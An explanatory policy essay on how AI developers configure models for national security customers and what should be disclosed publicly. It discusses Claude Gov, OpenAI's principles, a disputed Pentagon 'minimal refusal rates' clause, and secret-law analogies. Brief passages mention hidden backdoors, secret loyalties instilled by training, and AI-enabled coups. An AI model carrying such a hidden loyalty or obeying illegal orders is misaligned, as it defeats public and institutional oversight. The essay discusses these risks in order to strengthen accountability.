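# Public Disclosure of the Rules That Govern State Use of AI Models

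## How AI models are configured for governments, and what developers publish about it

Large language models are AI systems that respond to written requests with text or computer code and increasingly carry out computer tasks on their own. Developers sell them to governments as well as to the public, and US national security agencies can use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment and strategic planning. The publicly available versions refuse a few requests that agencies need answered. An analyst who tracks arms smugglers, for example, has to be able to ask about weapons. Developers therefore supply governments with versions that follow different rules, and the public sees little of those rules. These rules affect people who never use the models, such as those whose messages an agency reads or whose visa applications it decides. One proposal would keep the full instructions classified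 and publish only the kinds of behavior for which the developer has relaxed its rules, the prohibitions that never change, and who may make these decisions.

The rules for the public versions are easier to find. Developers in several countries now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents model specs and notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, for the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The baseline is the behavior of a developer's general-access model. A relaxed behavior is something that a government version will do but the baseline model would refuse or limit. A government configuration is the full set of changes that a developer makes for a state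 customer.

### The layers that set a model's behavior

The deepest layer is training. A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, then trains it further on examples of the behavior it wants, adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that behavior more likely. Anthropic says that at this stage Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training material, which includes conversations in which the document might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Later versions of Claude can learn from this material.

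OpenAI also trains its models to follow its Model Spec, but they don't always do so. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several causes. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach unwanted behavior. Training examples can't cover every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. As a result, outsiders can't tell from a model's odd behavior alone whether OpenAI intended it. OpenAI gives this as a reason to publish a spec, which helps people tell mistakes from intended behavior.

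Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. A developer can use it to teach a model the vocabulary of defense reports, or to stop the model from refusing documents because they have secrecy markings. The change is stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it directly, and its limits may be unclear. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that training Claude in even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model. If that holds for government versions, training away one refusal may weaken others that the developer didn't mean to change.

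The system prompt is text that comes before the conversation. Users typically do not see it, and it is very easy to change. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, followed by system-level rules, which only OpenAI can write. Next come the instructions of the outside developer who builds an application, then those of the user, and last the guidelines, which context alone can override. Root rules cover matters such as catastrophic risk and direct physical harm, and no message can override them. Taken at face value, this means that OpenAI could not lift a root rule for an army by editing a prompt; it would have to train a different model or write a different spec. OpenAI may also insert system messages that outside developers do not know about, so an agency that buys access in the ordinary way may not know every instruction its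 model has been given.

People in the industry call the filters and monitoring around a model the safety stack. A filter is typically a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them, regardless of what the model would have done. Monitoring means watching use for signs of abuse, after which the company can warn a customer or cut it off. It is not unusual for these safeguards to differ between customers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, customers who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. For a state customer, the monitoring may change more than the filters. A developer's staff cannot see activity on a classified network unless the customer lets them, and OpenAI accepts in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* that in highly sensitive environments its visibility "may appropriately be limited".

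The last layer consists of the usage policy and the contract, which bind people but do not change the software. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and a contract can narrow or widen that list for a particular customer.

Because a developer can change each layer separately, a change in one reveals little about the others. A contract may permit an agency to analyze intercepted messages while the model still refuses to do so. Or fine-tuning may produce a model that will do what the contract forbids, and a filter or the customer's own discipline then has to prevent it. Predicting what a government version will do requires knowing all of its training, prompt, filters and contract, which published documents cover only in part.

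### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic first publicly relaxed its rules for government use in 2024, when it announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for a selected group of government agencies. The announcement came as it brought two Claude 3 models to Amazon's cloud marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. The exceptions allow legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats have time to act. All other restrictions stayed, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. At that point the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a step on the scale Anthropic uses to match its safeguards to the dangers of a model's abilities.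 A citizen could learn a fair amount from the announcement, but Anthropic did not name the agencies or explain who selects them.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for US national security customers. Agencies at the highest level were already using them. Anthropic said the models were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, working in languages that matter to national security, and analyzing cybersecurity data. It also wrote that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

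That phrase has at least two readings. A general-access model might decline to summarize a document because its markings make it look like a leak, and the phrase could mean only that the government models don't do this. That would be a very small change for people with security clearance. It could also mean that the models help with whatever the classified material is about, including tasks the baseline model would refuse. Anthropic gave no refusal figures, categories of request or list of remaining refusals. It said the models went through the same rigorous safety testing as every other Claude model, but the announcement contains no results, and the same test can produce different results for different models. Outside researchers cannot run the tests themselves because Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments.

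The current *Usage Policy* gives Anthropic more room than the 2024 exceptions did. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor use restrictions to the public mission and legal authorities of certain governmental customers, provided that the restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause names no agency, no permitted use, and no ban that applies under every contract. Its effect could be large, because ordinary customers may not use Claude to develop weapons, run targeting software, track people without their consent, or suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. They also may not use it for battlefield management or predictive policing.

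The policy also says that when an ordinary customer uses Claude to recommend a decision about public benefits, asylum or citizenship, a qualified person must generally review the recommendation, and the customer must tell the individual affected that AI helped produce it. The government clause covers "use restrictions", and its wording leaves unclear whether a contract could also drop the duty to inform. An asylum seeker may have no other way of knowing that a model was used in the case.

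Askell and colleagues write that the constitution Anthropic uses in training is for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. The web version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, still carried this scope clause in late November 2026. Anthropic does not say which specialized models it means or which parts of the constitution they do not fit. Claude Gov is the obvious candidate, but a reader cannot confirm that.

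Anthropic says it will keep evaluating how best to ensure that models outside the scope of its constitution meet the document's "core objectives". It does not specify whether those objectives include the hard constraints, a short list of things Claude should never do whatever its instructions, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. If they do, the constraints apply in every configuration, whoever the customer is. If they do not, the published list of absolute limits covers only the public product. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell Claude's intended behaviors from unintended ones, but readers cannot use it this way for models it does not cover.

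### What OpenAI has published

The October 2025 Model Spec opens with two tiers of commitments that OpenAI calls red-line principles. As written, the first tier applies "across all deployments" and has no exceptions. In it, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models to facilitate severe harms, including war crimes, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic processes.

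Transparency belongs to the second tier, which covers only the products OpenAI sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI promises users of these products access to the important rules behind a model's behavior. It also promises further disclosure when it adapts that behavior significantly, for instance through system messages or because of local laws, and especially where fundamental human rights are at stake. OpenAI encourages organizations and outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require it, saying this may not make sense in every case. It adds that users can always get a transparent experience from the consumer products. That helps an office worker with an opaque company chatbot, but not a person whose file a police force runs through a model, because that person is not a user.

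OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new text, which is reorganized around five values, the first of them faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company also dropped most of its rules on style and concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The limit on the transparency promise appears to have survived, because both tiers fall under the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged after comparing the two versions.

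For state customers OpenAI has a separate five-page text, the Principles for National Security Partnerships. OpenAI begins with the question of who gets to decide how governments use AI, and answers that accountable democratic institutions should, instead of unaccountable regimes or a small group of private actors. After some general principles about public benefit, choice of partners, democratic oversight and human judgment, it lists what it will not support:

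- Mass domestic surveillance. This takes in "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them, retaliation against people who lawfully exercise their rights, and fabricated evidence.
- Systems that make or automatically trigger decisions about an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services. An automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest is one of OpenAI's examples.
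- Use of force without appropriate human judgment. OpenAI does not ask for a human decision on every action of a system. It asks that people make informed choices about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other constraints. Targeting work is allowable under closer review.
- Evasion of law and oversight, which covers help with genocide or war crimes as well as attempts to get around elections, audits or approval requirements.

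OpenAI declines to rule out intelligence operations or offensive military ones as such.

The Spec's red line for all deployments concerns mass surveillance, while the national security principles concern mass *domestic* surveillance, which OpenAI defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. An agency that monitored another country's population on a massive scale would seem to cross the Spec's line but not the one in the principles, and neither document explains which line a government configuration follows.

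OpenAI lists "model behavior specifications" among the possible safeguards for a sensitive partnership, along with contractual restrictions and oversight of the customer. It may therefore write specs for particular state customers, though the principles include none. OpenAI also describes a process for deciding individual cases, which it likens to the common law. Each documented application of the principles sets a precedent, and the resulting "case law" makes them clearer over time. Common law does this because courts publish their judgments, so later litigants can cite them. OpenAI plans to share the precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, and to communicate any resulting change to the principles. People outside the company would see the amended principle without the case that led to it.

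### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to learn more than these published texts disclose. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an article in the US news outlet The Intercept, described a contract document that the outlet had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The document, version "P00003", expands a two-year prototype deal from 2025 worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates".

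The document does not describe the set of requests over which the refusal rate is measured. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means the model has little or no safeguards. It could also mean something closer to the milder reading of Claude Gov, that the model does not refuse material because it is marked secret.

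OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. Its spokesperson said the document looked like an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Between the lawyer's last two statements, a Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft, admitted to being unsure what it was, promised a full account and then stopped replying.

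The draft explanation may well be true, since contracts go through drafts and a records office can release the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both parties and dated 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, though the wording of that version is in dispute. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it is not in the one it signed. Neither described what the Mission Models refuse, or how often, and a contract could contain the same request in other words.

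The relevant terms would likely be in the contract OpenAI signed on 27 February, soon after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The contract extends OpenAI's services across the military's classified networks. It has a section under the same heading, on the testing and refinement of OpenAI Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

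## The proposal to publish categories, prohibitions and decision authority

Several researchers have proposed ways for governments and developers to publish more than a blacked-out contract while keeping sensitive details secret. The idea began with models that anyone can use.

### Where the idea comes from

A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about a California AI bill wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They agreed that the public should be able to read developers' specs, partly because problems would come to light sooner with more readers. Their most important reason was that AI systems were becoming part of the economy and government, and people deserve to know the principles behind them "as a matter of basic democratic rights". They mentioned redaction only for safety cases, which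 are developers' arguments that their models will not cause a catastrophe. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues that Congress could require companies to publish system specifications, including what they design their systems to refuse.

A classified spec is harder because publishing it may help an adversary. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, covers this case. It describes the risk that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whom leaders now need for a coup, and who might refuse to take part. In one scenario, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would obey illegal orders. Someone who could read the spec might notice the missing rule before the army deployed the robots.

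Forethought therefore recommends that developers share the full spec of a military model with several stakeholders and publish a redacted version. More people could then notice a danger and intervene, and public scrutiny would put pressure on anyone whose spec could help a coup. If preventing coups were the only aim, Forethought would publish everything. It accepts redaction where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse a model or expose trade secrets. Even then, it wants the full information to go to:

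- a significant number of the developer's employees
- officials in the executive branch
- members of the legislature, including several from every major party
- expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors

Academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists would also see the information where possible. Auditors would need deep enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions appropriate, so that officials without technical training could hold developers to account. Forethought also wants legal protection for whistleblowers in case the other measures fail.

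It matters who receives the full rules. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, quoted in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, sixteen companies promised public transparency about how they manage risk, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share fuller details with trusted actors, including their home governments. That may work for the dangers of a public model, but when the home government is the customer, it leaves the full rules with the party they should limit. Forethought's list of recipients avoids this by including opposition legislators and outside auditors. Many people on the list have no security clearance, though, so for a classified spec it would probably shrink to some employees, officials, legislators and auditors.

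Forethought's later article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, is less confident about some of these recipients. Companies are poorly placed to police government use, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data about it. Legislatures often lack access and expertise. OpenAI has since started an initiative to help oversight bodies build the expertise and tools they need, which it announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026).

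The same Forethought article calls on researchers to design and stress-test specifications for government use. A model that refuses too much would be useless to an agency, but one with no limits could help overthrow a civilian government. Forethought wants researchers to work out how models should behave in many borderline cases and to win broad public support for a minimal set of constraints. If nobody does this work, a government may have little to disclose beyond a list of restrictions that its supplier removed.

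Publishing a spec also doesn't show that a model follows it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, proposes that developers regularly report on adherence. In the system card, which describes a new model and its test results, the developer would report a result for every behavior in the spec or explain why it did not test that behavior. After release, the developer would keep measuring adherence and publish the results. It would also list significant violations and explain how it investigated and fixed each one. The developer would describe its procedures too, such as whether a particular employee is responsible for adherence and whether staff can report serious violations.

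Chan accepts that some of this is sensitive, since a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers get past safety filters, and suggests that the published version can have more redactions than the version for a government client. Giving the government the fuller version protects it from a careless supplier, but protecting citizens from the government would require the results to reach someone independent of both. Chan also discusses "downstream specs" from organizations that adapt a model by prompting or fine-tuning it. These would include an intelligence agency that writes its own system prompt, so a summary of only the developer's work could miss the agency's changes.

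### Five levels of disclosure

The public summary discloses less than Forethought's redacted spec. It lists only the relaxed categories, the invariant prohibitions and the decision authority, without any of the spec's text. The table places it among five levels of disclosure and compares them on the four parts of a meaningful check.

| Level | What the public receives | Learn of a changed rule | Object to it | Recognize a breach | Take it to someone able to act |
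|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | The existence of a special configuration, and its customers | Only that some rules differ | Only to the whole arrangement | No | No |
| 2 | The public summary | Yes, by category | Yes | Rarely, without an insider | Partly |
| 3 | The redacted text | Yes, outside the redactions | Yes | Somewhat more often | Partly |
| 4 | The full text | Yes | Yes, in detail | More often, but the model's answers stay secret | Partly |

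At Level 0, citizens depend on leaks and lawsuits. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in September 2026 it was still waiting for three of the companies' contracts for classified networks. A company can have strong internal controls and still be at Level 0. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes a seven-person body of senior staff that would review the most sensitive government contracts before the company signs them and report yearly inside the company. This would give employees, but not citizens, a check.

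Claude Gov is roughly at Level 1. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, including similar information about a model's five largest government contracts. Voluntary disclosure is not improving, since the average score across all the index's questions fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Knowing the customer lets people protest or send a records request to the right office, but they can't object to a particular rule or notice a breach of one, because they don't know any of the rules.

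The largest improvement comes at Level 2, where people can find out that a category relevant to them has changed and ask candidates or legislators about it. Developers have so far published only parts of such a summary. Anthropic's 2024 announcement covered permitted uses and remaining restrictions but not who decides. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its published principles apply to its existing work for the Pentagon. The public therefore has a list of prohibitions for that work but no list of relaxed model behaviors.

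Breaches remain hard to recognize at Level 2. The model's answers to an analyst stay on a classified network, so the person a forbidden request was about would see only a consequence, such as a refused visa. An insider would have to notice the breach, and published prohibitions would at least give that insider a clear rule to cite.

The value of Level 3 depends on what remains after redaction. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats disclosure to the public as best but notes that the public might not be able to do much with redacted code. A spec should be more useful because it is in ordinary language. But a redacted text can also be nearly empty, as OpenAI's contract is on Mission Models, and then a good one-page summary is more useful. OpenAI published some clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, including a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S.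 persons' private information". The Intercept objected in March 2026 that these were only snippets and that nobody could verify the company's account of the rest.

To address this, *Make The Prompt Public*, a post from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the developer give a reason for each deletion and that an outside body confirm that the missing part contains what the developer claims. The post's made-up example is a list of dangerous bomb-making methods, which a body of scientists has read and approved.

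Even Level 4 has limits. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, described some of them in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking only for himself. The constitution often asks Claude to weigh several considerations, so a reader can't predict the result. A reader also can't rule out a backdoor, such as a password that makes the model obey one person.

At every level, the last part of the check depends on institutions outside the document. A summary can show which office approved a rule, but that office may not want to investigate itself, so a court or committee with power over it must already exist. This is a good reason to give citizens a public summary and give auditors and legislators the full text. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar mix of general public disclosures, redacted reports and secure audits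 for models that companies use only internally.

### Describing the relaxed categories

The list of relaxed categories is the newest part of the summary and probably the hardest to write. A relaxation is relative to a baseline, and the obvious baseline is the developer's published spec. But the public version may not include every detail, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and OpenAI's models don't fully follow it. If the public model already helps with something the spec forbids, allowing a government version to do the same relaxes a written rule without changing the model's behavior.

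The general-access model's actual behavior is a better baseline, because anyone can test it. The Intercept reports, for instance, that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. But this baseline changes when a developer makes its public model more permissive, and a category can then disappear from the government list even though the government model behaves as it did before. Developers also have versions between the public and government ones. OpenAI runs a trusted-access program for cyber defense with partners in several countries, and compared with that version, a government model might seem to have no relaxed cyber behavior.

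A summary should therefore name one general-access model, with its release date, as the baseline. When the developer adopts a new baseline, it should publish comparisons with both the old and new ones. For each category, readers also need to know whether the developer changed the model or only gave permission in the contract.

A category is probably specific enough if readers can tell whether it might concern them, and if it doesn't combine a task that most people would accept with one that many would reject. "National security problem sets", the phrase in the Pentagon document, is far too broad, while "translating calls from fishing boats in one harbor" would reveal an operation. "Analysis of communications" fails both tests because it covers a foreign army's radio traffic as well as residents' private messages. Stating whose data the model analyzes solves most of the problem, and stating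 what the agency does with the results solves more. Anthropic's 2024 examples, such as identifying covert influence campaigns, were clear about the purpose but not about whose data would be analyzed. A category can include all this without naming a target or a source, although critics argue that adversaries could combine even general categories with other information.

Many relaxations are changes of degree. A public model might answer general questions about explosives and refuse detailed ones, while the government version gives more detail. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" is too vague to describe such a change. A useful entry would cover one type of request and give both models' refusal rates on the same test questions, such as 85% for the public model and 5% for the government model. The developer could keep the questions secret and let auditors check them, or publish broad bands instead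 of exact rates.

Refusal rates don't capture some changes of degree, such as a model analyzing a million people's messages instead of one person's, or recommending an arrest instead of summarizing evidence. For these, the entry has to state the limit directly, for example how many people one request may cover. Chan also warns that adherence figures are hard to interpret, since it may be unclear what 95 percent means or whether 98 percent is much better. When a single answer could cause a catastrophe, 98 percent is a poor result.

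Developers change their models often, so a summary can quickly become misleading. Carlsmith argued that companies should have to publish changes to a constitution within a short time. Under that rule, if Anthropic replaced its long document with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive says, people would find out and could protest. For an intelligence agency, immediate publication is risky because adding a category just before an operation could reveal the operation. Publishing on fixed dates, say every three months, would hide when a change was made, provided the agency also published a notice when nothing had changed. The public could then go up to three months without knowing about an objectionable relaxation of the rules, but the agency could tell auditors and legislators immediately.

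After any fine-tuning, the developer would also need to retest the categories it did not mean to change, because a list of intended relaxations could leave out accidental ones.

### An invented example

The summary below is fictional, as are the developer Larkfield, its models and the agency.

In an invented example, version 3 of a public summary, dated 1 September 2026, covers Larkfield Analyst, a model for the Foreign Assessments Office. It compares the model with the 12 May 2026 release of Tern 4, Larkfield's general-access model, and lists all three categories of relaxed behavior. Larkfield Analyst (1) translates and summarizes documents with secrecy markings, some of which Tern 4 refuses; (2) analyzes intercepted messages of people outside the country and infers who they are and whom they know, which Tern 4 refuses to do; and (3) explains in detail how smugglers hide and transport weapons,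 refusing under 10 percent of the detailed questions in the test set, while Tern 4 refuses over 80 percent. The summary also lists prohibitions that apply to every Larkfield model and every customer. The models may not give significant help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; recommend arresting, detaining or attacking a particular person; profile residents based on political views, religion or lawful protest; or help hide activity from courts, parliament or inspectors. Larkfield's head of safety and the Office's chief lawyer must both approve any new relaxed category, and nobody may waive a prohibition. Category 3 is new since version 2, published on 1 June 2026, and the next version is due on 1 December 2026.

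Suppose a woman in this country exchanges messages every week with her brother abroad. From category 2 she can learn that the Office may use the model to analyze his messages and work out whom he knows, which would include her. She could ask her member of parliament whether the Office may then look into residents the model finds this way. She would not find the answer in the summary, but without the summary she would not have known to ask. A journalist could put detailed questions about smuggling to Tern 4 and see whether it refuses most of them. A lawyer could see that category 3 appeared between June and September and ask the two officials why.

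The woman could not learn whether the Office had ever analyzed her brother's messages, how many other people's messages it had analyzed, or whether it also uses another company's model with different rules. She could not check how often Larkfield Analyst refuses in practice, or whether the summary matches the secret spec. However, a commitment (a short published code that fixes the secret text) would reveal later changes to the spec.

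If an analyst got the model to recommend detaining a woman's brother, she would see only the detention. Even if an insider told her about the recommendation, she would find only two offices in the summary, the ones that approved the rules. The power to relax a rule is different from the power to investigate a breach, so a good summary would also name an office that can investigate.

### False and vague summaries

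A developer or agency can leave anything it wants to hide out of its published rules. Chan argues that published specs in general are unlikely to include objectionable behavior such as secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group. A high score for adherence to a published spec therefore doesn't show that such behavior is absent.

The AI Futures Project answers that companies always have reasons to lie about their products, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. If a chief executive published one spec and had staff train the model on another, an employee could report it, and the company could face charges of securities fraud at the least. This deterrent works only if the published text contains a claim that could be false. In the invented example,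 the sentence ruling out other relaxed categories is that claim. Without it, leaving out a category would be an omission rather than a lie.

The argument is weaker for classified models. Investors and journalists can't examine them, and employees may face prosecution for talking about them. The government would have to bring the fraud case, but it is also the customer and may have asked for the omission. In the United States, it would help to adopt Forethought's proposals to let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress and to give the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in those agencies. Forethought's 2025 report adds audits for secret loyalties, in which independent auditors would have access to the training data and the inside of the model.

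Carlsmith thinks preventing a hidden backdoor would take comprehensive oversight of the whole company. A public summary could not provide that. It would be more useful against rule relaxations that officials consider justified and would defend if asked. These are probably much more common than deliberate deception.

Chan also warns that if developers have to show that their models follow a spec, they may make the rules vague or leave out the ones that are hard to follow. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the argument that detailed specs can make it easier to hold a company liable, which gives developers a legal reason to do the same. The paper reports that in a 2023 survey, only three of ten leading developers disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Later, 12 of 14 disclosed this, but few published detailed specs, which fits the concern about vagueness.

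Chan replies that developers might still work on the difficult behaviors internally and describe their efforts once they succeed. With a classified model, nobody outside could tell whether they had done so. A standard form would probably help more. Australian government agencies must follow a national standard for the structure and content of their public statements about AI, and *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) collected 101 of these statements. When every agency answers the same questions, readers can easily spot an evasive answer. A form for government configurations could require agencies to state, for each category, whose data the model analyzes, which baseline applies and how often each model refuses. An agency could still answer vaguely, but auditors who had read the full text could reject the answer.

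## The argument that classified AI rules are secret law

Critics of secret law offer a reason to make agencies fill in such a form. Secret law means rules that authorize or limit state power but that the state withholds from the people they affect. Applied to AI, the argument is that rules giving the state power over people should be public, and that a government's spec for an AI model can work as such a rule because it helps determine what officials can do to very large numbers of people. The public should therefore know the substance of the spec, even if much of the text stays secret. Few people dispute that laws should be public, but it is much less clear that a spec works like a law.

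### Why laws should be public

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case for publication in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He described eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to keep the rules from the people who must follow them, since nobody can obey a rule they have no way of knowing. That reason hardly applies to a model's spec, which citizens don't have to obey. But Fuller also argued that people need to be able to criticize laws, and that when laws are hard to find, nothing stops officials from disregarding them. Both points apply to a spec, since readers could object to a relaxed restriction on the model or point out that an agency had ignored a prohibition.

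Fuller allowed exceptions, such as for research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* compares this example to the Manhattan Project and takes Fuller to mean that only something like an emergency could justify secrecy, even for laws that don't regulate citizens' behavior. A spec for a weapons-design model might qualify, but one for a model that sorts visa applications year after year would not.

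The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) that secret law wrongs citizens even if it never affects them, because laws help them understand what kind of state they belong to and what it does in their name. Goitein makes a similar point in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, and adds three practical harms: people can't ask their representatives to change a rule they don't know about, officials who expect no scrutiny are more likely to abuse their power, and outside experts can't correct bad legal reasoning.

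Many of these harms can come from any government secret. Goitein thinks secret law is worse than the secret implementation of a public law because a law covers many situations and usually lasts long. She also thinks law is easier to publish than the details of its implementation, because rules give general direction and rarely contain the names, dates or targets that agencies need to protect. If that holds for AI, an agency could publish its rules for a model and keep its uses of the model secret.

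Goitein counts as law any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. She considers it secret even if some members of Congress have seen it. In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill similarly defines secret law as legal authorities that require compliance but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. He found secret law in all three branches of the US government. One growing source was classified additions to congressional committee reports, which statutes then cite. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on military AI provides for a secret annex.

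Goitein doubts that secret briefings for legislators can replace publication. She cites Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department office that issues binding legal advice, who observed that intelligence committees gain little by fighting the executive in secret, because they can't tell voters about a victory and voters may blame them if an attack follows. This is a problem for any plan that gives the full spec to legislators with security clearance and nothing to the public.

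### The secret reading of Section 215

The best-known case of secret law in the United States began with a public statute, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorized investigation, such as one into terrorism. An ordinary reader would have assumed the records needed some connection to a suspect.

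In May 2006 the court accepted a very different reading and allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect call records in bulk from telephone companies. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that investigators needed the whole collection to find the relevant records inside it, and that this made the whole collection relevant. The court required analysts to start each search from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and let them follow its contacts up to three steps out. But these limits were secret too, and in 2009 the court found that the NSA had broken them so often that they had never worked effectively.

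Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Some members knew about the court's reading from classified briefings but could not discuss it in public. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law.

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Within eight months a federal privacy oversight board concluded that the statute did not authorize the program, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. Judges, committee members and government lawyers had known about the program for years, but it ended only after the public learned of it.

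Some lawyers reject the label "secret law" in this case. *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (Donesa, 2014) questions it, and the Obama administration argued that Congress had approved the reading by renewing the statute after the classified briefings. The appeals court rejected this argument, reasoning that Congress could not have approved a program that many of its members did not know about.

The 2015 act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every surveillance court decision that contains a significant interpretation of law and release as much of it as practicable. Where national security rules out even a redacted version, the government must publish a summary of the interpretation instead. Officials still decide what counts as significant, and the requirement did little to make older rulings public. Goitein reported in 2016 that 25 to 30 opinions or orders from the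 decade before the leak were still classified, although the Attorney General had considered them significant.

The closest equivalent in a government's use of AI would be a secret interpretation of a published prohibition. Suppose an official decided that OpenAI's published ban on "unconstrained monitoring" does not cover any monitoring with a written purpose. The ban would stay on OpenAI's website but prohibit almost nothing. OpenAI plans to share the precedents from its own decisions only inside the company, which would hide this kind of interpretation. A public summary should therefore include each prohibition and any significant interpretation of it.

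A duty to publish legal opinions would not be enough. The surveillance court did not write a full opinion explaining why bulk collection was lawful until August 2013, after the leak, so in 2006 there was little reasoning to publish. For AI, the duty to publish should start when a model begins to do something new for an agency, even if no one has written a legal opinion about it.

### Whether a spec is a rule or a manual

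One objection is that a spec is more like an internal manual than a statute. It sets how a model responds to an analyst, but it gives the analyst no legal power and cannot make an illegal search legal. Armies keep many of their rules of engagement secret, and few people call those rules secret law. An agency could also do the same work with human analysts and a staff handbook, which it would not normally publish.

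This is right about legal authority, but a model's refusals can limit an agency in practice. An agency might have the legal power to examine a million people's messages but lack the staff. If its only suitable model refuses the task, the agency can't do it. If the developer removes the refusal, the agency can do it, and the change affects people much as a new legal power would, even though the statute is the same. Some changes to a spec matter far less, so whether an instruction amounts to secret law has to be judged case by case.

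Internal manuals can also work as rules for outsiders. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) includes terrorist watch lists among the programs that secret rules have governed. The rules for those lists are addressed to officials, but they determine which travelers the government searches or keeps off a plane.

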